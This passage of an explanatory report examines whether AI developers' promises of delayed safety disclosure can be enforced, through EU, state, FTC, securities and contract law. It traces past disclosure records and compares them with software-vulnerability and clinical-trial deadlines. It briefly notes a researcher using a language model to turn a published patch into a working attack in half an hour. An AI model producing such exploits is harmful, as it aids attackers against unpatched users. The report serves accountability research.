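The test under European law is whether a developer has placed a model on the Union market. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the developer first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Both copying the model onto a customer's own computers and providing access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, qualify. A restricted programme with one commercial partner in Europe would therefore probably count.

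According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Using a model to run a commercial security service for European customers could meet this test even if no customer has direct access to the model. It is much less clear that using a model only for the developer's own research would. The Commission's interpretation is not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

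The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches that level or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. Regulators can therefore know about a restricted model before the public does.

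Most of the paperwork goes to regulators and is not made public. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, can demand technical documentation. The public is entitled to a summary of the model's training content, which does not describe what the model can do or what its partners found.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice goes further. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that before signatories place a model on the market, they give the AI Office a Model Report on the risks they identified and how they reduced them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text, provides for the AI Office to keep this information confidential. Measure 10.2 provides for summarised public versions, with sensitive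 parts removed, but only if and insofar as they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Whether a developer has to publish anything is therefore open to dispute.

The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

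Only the Commission can impose these fines. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint under Article 89, but journalists do not have an equivalent right. The Commission may also lack the staff to follow up. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and create a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

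### Deceptive statements, share offerings and contracts

If no AI statute covers a promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their decisions about a product.

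The FTC has long applied this rule to companies that break published promises about privacy. In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle charges that it had shared users' information after telling them they could keep it private. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. As in this case, a first deceptive statement generally leads to an order about future conduct, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks that order.

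A promise to report on a restricted model fits this law less well. Facebook's users relied partly on its privacy settings when deciding what to post, but few people buy anything because a developer has promised to publish a report about a model they cannot use. The FTC would have a better case if a developer had used the promise to sell its public products, or had never intended to keep it.

In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, including any that show when a developer decided to miss a disclosure date. But the investigation does not show that anyone broke the law, and it may not cover disclosure promises. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. Some state consumer laws allow private suits, but California's unfair competition law,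 for example, requires the person suing to have lost money or property.

Securities law protects investors, and it becomes more important when a developer prepares to sell shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 lets people who bought or sold shares sue over a materially misleading statement if the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue the company without proving intent if there is a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files before a public offering.

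Neither rule makes a late safety report a violation. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The omission has to make something the company did say misleading. If a registration statement claims "we publish our findings within 90 days" when the company has already missed several such dates, an investor could challenge the claim, but would still have to show that it mattered to a reasonable investor. Observers can compare a developer's registration statement with its blog posts to see which promises it is prepared to defend in court, since promises that appear only in the blog posts are weaker.

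Few people can use contract law to enforce a promise of later disclosure. A public announcement is rarely a contract, because nobody has given the developer anything in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed by doing so, but a researcher who only waited for a report would struggle to show a loss. A partner can enforce a publication date if its agreement with the developer includes one. The agreement may instead forbid the developer to publish what the partner found. These agreements are normally private, so an outsider usually cannot tell which terms they contain.

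The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds no legal remedy. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed up to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump described this as the companies agreeing to "self-police". The accord is voluntary. Congress did not enact it, it carries no penalty, and no court or agency is responsible for ruling on breaches. Its main legal use may be through the ordinary law on misleading statements, which could apply if a company falsely told its customers or investors that it was following the accord.

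### A missed 90-day date

Suppose a large Californian developer gives a frontier model to twelve companies on 1 March 2027, including one each in New York, Illinois and Germany. The same day, the developer publishes a full system card, files its Model Report with the AI Office, and announces that it "will report publicly on what partners find within 90 days". That report is due on 30 May, but by 1 June the developer has not published it.

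| Who might act | What they would have to show |
|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and New York | The 90-day date is in the developer's framework, or the developer made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| Attorney general of Illinois | The developer made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk; the duty to follow a framework starts only in 2028 |
| European Commission | The developer failed to meet some duty under the AI Act, which does not require the 90-day report |
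| Federal Trade Commission | The promise misled customers about something that mattered to their decisions |
| Investors | They traded shares, and a statement about the report was materially misleading |
| Partner companies | Their own contracts include the date |
| Journalists, researchers and the general public | They have no claim unless the broken promise cost them something |

On these facts, probably nobody can enforce the promise. The developer published everything the statutes require on the first day, and the promise it missed went beyond what they require.

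If the developer had put the 90-day date in its framework, California and New York could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The statutes do not specify whether each further day of delay is a new violation. The developer could try to avoid a penalty by deleting the date on 20 May, before the report was due on 30 May. Read literally, the statutes would then give it until 19 June to publish the new framework and its reasons, and it would not miss a deadline by withholding the report on 30 May. An attorney general might answer that the old framework applied until the new one was public, and the statutes do not settle which reading is correct.

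An outsider who suspects a violation can still send the attorney general the saved text of the promise and evidence that the date has passed. Someone inside the company may be able to supply information that outsiders lack. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act and report it to the attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not protect them for telling a newspaper.

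Regulators have had little time to enforce any of these laws. As of mid-November 2026, SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, and the Commission has had the power to fine AI developers for less than four months. The New York and Illinois acts have not taken effect. An observer should therefore treat the penalties as untested, and look for a filed complaint or a published decision before accepting a claim that regulators are making a developer keep its promise.

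### Whether the law should set the date

California's legislature made the main argument for compulsory reporting in SB 53. It found that leading developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that only mandatory, standardised reports would give the public timely and accurate information. A developer that volunteers bad news today may lose customers to a rival that stays quiet. A common, binding deadline also removes that disadvantage, because both have to report.

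The same statute contains the argument for secrecy. The legislature justified keeping incident reports and internal-risk assessments from the public by finding that they may contain information that could threaten public safety. A fixed date for publishing full technical details would increase that risk, because a legislature cannot know in advance when a danger will have passed. In early November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch, and a strict legal limit of 90 days would expose any still unpatched by then.

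A deadline can also produce reports that contain little information. The state laws require "summaries" but set no minimum length, so a developer could comply with a few careful paragraphs. Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also makes it legally safer for them to promise very little. A developer that might have written "within 90 days" in a voluntary policy might instead write "as appropriate" in a statutory one.

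These objections apply much more strongly to compulsory publication of technical details than to a compulsory date for some kind of report. A legislature could require the developer to publish, by a set date, how many findings it is withholding, why it is withholding each group, and when it will next review them. The full report could go to a regulator on the same day. The states already require reasons for redactions, and developers already send fuller reports to the AI Office under the EU code. The proposed rule would let anyone see that a report was overdue without forcing the developer to reveal an unpatched flaw. It would not guarantee a useful report, and it would need a regulator willing to pursue late ones, which clinical-trial law has often lacked.

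## Checking how AI developers have kept earlier disclosure promises

If no regulator will enforce a promise, the best public evidence about it is how the developer has kept its earlier ones. An observer can assemble that evidence from announcements, news reports and saved web pages, with one row for each promise and five entries in each row:

- the exact words of the promise, with their date;
- the day it fell due;
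- the day the developer published;
- the delay between the two;
- what the published document left out.

Many promises have no due date. For these, the observer should leave the due date blank and measure the delay from an event users would have noticed, such as the model's release. This delay measures how long people went without the information but does not show that the developer broke its promise.

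The record should also include the promises that developers kept. Journalists tend to write about missing documents more than ones published on time, so a record built only from press coverage would make most developers look worse than they are.

The publication date should be that of the first version, which can be hard to find. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's short reports on its models, gives at most one date for each card, that of its latest update. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, although Google first published a card for that model on 16 April. The date for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, is 13 October. Google may have published the Argon card on the day of the announcement and revised it later, or published it thirteen days late. Only a copy of the page saved in early October could show which happened.

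| Promise | Made | Due | Published | Delay | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: discuss the GPT-2 release strategy again "in six months" | 14 February 2019 | 14 August 2019 | 20 August 2019 | 6 days | Nothing it had promised |
| OpenAI: release the full GPT-2 model "in a few months" | 20 August 2019 | No fixed date | 5 November 2019 | None on an ordinary reading | Nothing it had promised |
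| Google: publish reports on significant new models | July 2023 | No fixed date | 16 April 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days after release | Any mention of outside testing |
| Google: explain how governments and other outsiders help to assess risks | May 2024 | No fixed date | August 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a statement to the press | About five months after release | Names of outside testers in the reports of April to June |
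| xAI: publish a finished safety framework | February 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 days | A finished framework when Grok 4 came out in July |
| Anthropic: write sabotage risk reports on models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No fixed date | 10 February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 days after release | Anything that appears only in the internal version |
| Anthropic: publish a risk report every three to six months | 24 February 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | None apparent | Redacted passages |

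Only three of these seven promises had a due date that an outsider could work out. OpenAI missed one by six days, xAI missed another by more than three months, and Anthropic appears to have met the third. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often developers are late in general.

### A six-month promise about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It promised only to discuss this strategy publicly in six months. In May, it added that at that point it would also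 share a fuller analysis of the social effects of language models and explain how it decided what to release.

OpenAI posted its follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), on 20 August, six days after the six months ended. It released a model about half the size of the full one, a technical report, and a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models. It also planned to release the full model "in a few months", but said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the newly released model might change that plan. Outsiders could have recognised either reason if OpenAI had cited it for a delay.

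OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 protected less than it had in February. In its last post on the subject, also titled *GPT-2*, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give others a complete test case of a staged release.

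OpenAI published unwelcome findings as well as reassuring ones. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The company's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists "minimal evidence of misuse" among the reasons for releasing the larger models.

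This is a good record, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a harder promise today. A public discussion is easy to deliver, and nothing in the follow-up could have driven away a customer. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the February post, have also since left and helped to found Anthropic. The credit for keeping the GPT-2 promise may therefore belong to them rather than to the company.

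### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free on 25 March 2025, without publishing any information about safety tests. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

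Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the card "meager". Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and said a more detailed technical report would follow.

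Whether the card was late depends on which commitment an observer applies. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* relies on Google's voluntary commitment to the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public releases. The wording it quotes covers what Google must publish but not when. Critics reasonably assumed that a safety report should be ready when the public starts using a model, because it is most useful then. But Google never put that date in writing, so the 22 days show poor practice but do not prove that Google broke a promise.

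Google's position on the technical report was similar. In the card, it promised to publish the report once the Gemini 2.5 series was "generally available", and it controlled when that would happen. On 9 May, more than six weeks after the public started using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google still described general availability as in the future. It published a longer report in late June. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes this as months after the release, but Google could say that it had published the report when it promised to.

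Google's promise about outside testing was less open to dispute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models' risks. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that in April the company did not answer when asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers to the model card, but it did not name any until August, when 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its pledge. It then told TIME that the institute and other third parties had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

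PauseAI calls the silence in April an explicit violation. The Seoul commitment has no deadline either, but leaving a direct question unanswered is hard to reconcile with it. The British government, which had co-hosted the summit, responded more mildly. In a written answer headed *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government expected all signatories to keep their agreements, and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers.

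### xAI's placeholder framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was another signatory at Seoul. The signatories had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had failed to do everything they had promised.

xAI did publish a document in February, but it was a draft that Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes as largely placeholders. The company set itself a new date, 10 May, for a finished version. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from The Midas Project's findings. The more complete framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August.

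The delay is 102 days counting from xAI's own deadline in May, or about six months if the February draft does not count as a framework. The record should include both figures, each beside the promise it is measured against. It also needs an entry for what was missing, because anyone who looked only for a document with the right title in February would have marked xAI as on time.

xAI released a major model while the framework was overdue. In July, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted, the company launched Grok 4 with no safety report of any kind. A delay that spans a launch matters more than one of the same length in a quiet period, because users have to decide whether to trust the model without the information.

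### Punctual and missing documents in 2026

Anthropic kept an undated promise in February 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable. Its policy required such a report only for models that crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like. It still published the report on 10 February, five days after the model's release (Anthropic, 2026). The public received an "external-facing version", so its release should not be counted as publication of everything Anthropic's staff had read.

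Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on time, when it released the model on 19 February. About a week earlier, however, it had upgraded Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems, without publishing a new card. When asked, Google pointed to tests of the earlier model and said its additional evaluations had confirmed that the upgrade was safe to launch. Model Republic infers from the timing that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, the public used an unannounced model for seven days with only its predecessor's card available.

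That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. A promise to document each "new model" lets the developer decide when an upgrade counts as one, just as Google decided in 2025 that an experimental release did not need a card. Anthropic (2025) similarly says in its *Transparency Hub* that it publishes a card or an addendum with each new model family. The word "with" makes the release day the deadline, which is better than the White House wording, but Anthropic still decides what counts as a new family.

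### What the scoring studies measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company earned a point for each indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

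The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed at least ten months after the others, came last with 13.3%.

For judging a promise of later disclosure, the indicators on public reporting are a better guide than the overall score. OpenAI failed two of these seven indicators, those for describing its model's limitations and appropriate uses, so it scored 71% on that commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

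A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights, but a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. A missing document is much stronger evidence of a breach when the company had promised to publish it. Even then, the researchers could have missed something, since companies often remove documents or bury them deep in their websites.

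High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those whose models produced neither passed automatically.

The study does not measure whether companies published their reports on time. A company earned the same point for a report published on launch day as for one published nine months later, as long as both came out before the end of 2024. The trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro came after that date, so it did not affect Google's score.

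The figures in such studies are also worth checking before quoting. The average score for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8%.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how open companies are, not whether they keep their promises. It scores them on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The 13 companies scored in 2025 averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts the average at 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

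This drop in the average score overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. Some companies' scores did drop sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. But because the test also changed, these drops don't measure only changes in the companies.

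The companies' willingness to cooperate is easier to compare from year to year. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic was one of two companies that prepared a report in 2024 but left the researchers to collect the information themselves in 2025. When a company stops answering questions, outsiders lose a way to check its promises, even if it has not broken any.

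### When the developer rewrites the promise

If a record counts only missed dates, a developer can avoid having any counted by weakening or withdrawing each promise before it is due. These changes therefore need separate entries that give the old and new wording, the date of the change, and whether the developer announced it.

Observers can easily miss a promise that a developer has since removed. In the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the opening paragraph promised regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, 23 days later, Google had dropped that sentence from the paragraph and added one saying that it might update its model cards from time to time. Google may still have meant to publish the reports, but anyone who first read the paragraph after the change would have found no such promise there to check.

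Anthropic was more open about a change it made in 2024. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. The company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is sensible and the breach was small. However, the longer interval would have made Anthropic late less often even if its staff worked no faster, so the record should show both intervals.

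Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In version 3, Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and declined to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

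Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but this is not a commitment that outsiders could enforce.

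In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the new policy contained no hard commitments. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, and also decides what counts as a good argument. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If that is accurate, Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on the promise as they did.

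Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document, that it announced the change, and that old versions remain on its website. These points are in its favour and distinguish the rewrite from a quiet deletion. But competition is a weak reason for withdrawing this particular promise. Anthropic already had competitors when it published the policy in September 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when rivals have not stopped. Even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, observers have learned that it may withdraw a demanding promise before having to act on it.

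The new policy also contains promises that are easier to check than the old ones. Outsiders could rarely have told whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough to justify continuing, but anyone can see whether it has published a risk report within six months of the last one. It published one in February 2026 and another in August, which appears to meet the schedule even if it published none in between. Confirming this requires the exact dates, because if the first report appeared on 24 February, the second was due by 24 August. The next report is due by February 2027.

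Other promises in the policy are harder to follow:

- Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that it could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed in public. Only the company knows the day on which it makes that determination.
- It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, and report on its progress. GovAI notes that Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments. In April 2026, the company announced that it had met two of them, but one was to complete an internal report, which outsiders cannot read.
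- It must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures about once a year. The clause on this review does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between February and July 2026. An observer who accuses the company of missing a deadline should therefore cite both the version that contained the promise and the version in force when the deadline passed.

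## Comparing with deadlines in software security and clinical trials

Three dated promises are too few to show how often AI developers publish on time. Software security and medicine have had thousands of publication deadlines, and people in both fields have counted how often they were met. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has extended its own deadline for publishing them in 10 of 2,103 cases. In the largest study of clinical trials in the United States, sponsors met their legal deadline for posting results about 41% of the time. Much of that gap probably comes from who holds the information when it is due.

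### Deadlines that the finder controls

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure with a fixed deadline, the researcher who found the flaw publishes the details on the due date, whether or not the vendor (the company or open-source project responsible for the software) has released a patch. The vendor can ask for more time but cannot prevent publication, because the researcher already has the full write-up.

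The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from researchers to vendors, has worked this way since October 2000. It announced then that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the flaw had been patched, except in extenuating circumstances (CERT/CC 2000). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the group may publish sooner if attackers are using a flaw and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard, and it may decide not to publish a report. An observer therefore cannot conclude that CERT/CC has broken its commitment just because it has not published a flaw after 45 days.

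According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. After the team introduced a 90-day deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another released security updates twice as often. The team does not name either vendor, so outsiders cannot check these examples.

Project Zero's overall figures are easier to check because its issue tracker is public. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Vendors that were going to miss the 90-day deadline therefore still had a strong reason to hurry, and they fixed four out of five of the overdue flaws during the grace period.

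These percentages measure how fast vendors fix flaws. The team itself has almost always disclosed on time. The 10 extensions include those for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws that the team held back for 216 days, and for four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, held back for between 136 and 174 days. Another four were for flaws that attackers were already using, which normally have a 7-day deadline.

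Vendors probably meet Project Zero's deadlines more often than they would meet most other researchers' deadlines. Schoen (2022), who analysed the team's reports from 2019 to 2021, warned that vendors may act faster on them because Project Zero is a trusted source and does publish. His table of deadlines also covers only flaws that vendors eventually fixed, and vendors overran both the deadline and the grace period for 18 of those 346, or 5%. Adding the eight flaws that were overdue and still unfixed raises this to about 7%. By contrast, Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 open-source projects and knows of patches for only about one flaw in eight. Many of those reports were recent, however, and volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software.

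### Announcing that a deadline exists

Until 2025, outsiders usually learned of a Project Zero deadline only after it had passed. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out, all within about a week of reporting a flaw. It holds back all technical details until the deadline. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, joined the trial.

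The trial was meant to help companies that build products from other companies' components. A phone maker, for example, may not know that the firm supplying its graphics chip has a patch ready. Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, since they contain nothing that would make a flaw much easier to find. He accepted that they might bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws nobody else could fix, but hoped few people would be alarmed, because it is widely accepted that complex software contains flaws.

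The notices let an outside observer see what is overdue. By 3 November 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's entries on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page. Vendors had closed 37 of these in time and 3 within the following two weeks. The other 6 were still unfixed, including 5 in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The two oldest had been due on 15 June. Each entry has a reference number, so anyone can check the issue tracker to see whether Project Zero published Google's unfixed flaws as promptly as it publishes other companies'.

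Anthropic's disclosure ledger would allow the same check if it gave the date of each report.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

A 90-day deadline makes sense if the researcher is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. AI has made that less likely. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others found and published the same kind of flaw within hours.

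Larger counts suggest the same trend as these individual cases. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it is receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though some of that increase could come from people sending more reports of every kind. Some maintainers have begun to doubt that secrecy is worth the trouble. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes one, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret.

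Project Zero replaced its disclosure policy on 13 November 2026. Under the old rules, if a vendor patched a flaw in time, the team published the details 30 days after the patch (see the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*). Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, regardless of when the vendor patches it.

| Day on which the vendor releases a patch | Publication under the old policy | Publication under the new policy |
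|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 |

For now, the new policy delays publication of flaws that vendors patch quickly, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. That will change as the period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich does not say whether the shorter periods will apply to flaws already reported by then, so a flaw reported on 15 January 2027 could be due for publication on 15 April under the current period or on 16 March under the 60-day period.

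The new rule is much easier for outsiders to apply because Project Zero dropped the grace period and no longer has to agree with the vendor on whether a flaw is fixed before setting the date. Silvanovich said these negotiations were becoming unmanageable because the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. The team still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using, details that others have already published, and rare cases such as Spectre and Meltdown.

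Anthropic's revised policy, announced three days later, adopts a 30-day deadline for serious flaws a year before Project Zero does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out that the two teams disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time. Project Zero gives every flaw the same period because severity affects how much harm an attacker could do, but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. Project Zero's approach also suits outsiders better, since they may not know a flaw's rating while the flaw is still secret.

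Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut could backfire. They might fix the flaws it reported before more dangerous ones that had no deadline, or decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. The team phased in the change partly for these reasons. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up". The same article reports that VulnCheck has counted 100,000 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. If maintainers can't keep up, researchers will have to publish more unpatched flaws or grant more extensions. Outsiders should watch how often Project Zero does each, because its record comes from a period when vendors nearly always had a patch ready.

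### One year to post the results of a trial

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually a company, university or government agency, controls the results and may not like them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received the results of 74 antidepressant trials. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the outcome look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

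Congress set a deadline for reporting clinical trial results in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, apart from the earliest safety studies. Sponsors must submit summary results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within one year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. They can delay submission if the FDA has not yet approved the product, or if they show good cause. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled which trials the law covers.

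In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured how well sponsors complied with the law. They downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019, identified the trials whose results were legally due, and checked whether and when sponsors had submitted them. Sponsors submitted results on time for 1,722 of 4,209 trials (40.9%), and by the end of the study they had done so for 2,686 (63.8%). The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the legal limit.

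Companies had about three times the odds of complying that universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors had. Sponsors with many trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with few, probably because they employ staff to handle the paperwork. Piller (2020), in *FDA and NIH let clinical trial sponsors keep results secret and break the law*, found that 30 of the 184 sponsors with results due from at least five trials had never met a deadline.

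A later government audit covered a much smaller sample and found almost the same overall reporting rate as the Lancet study. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2022) examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had submitted results on time for 35 trials (49%), late for 12, and not at all for 25. In total, they had reported results for about 65% of the trials.

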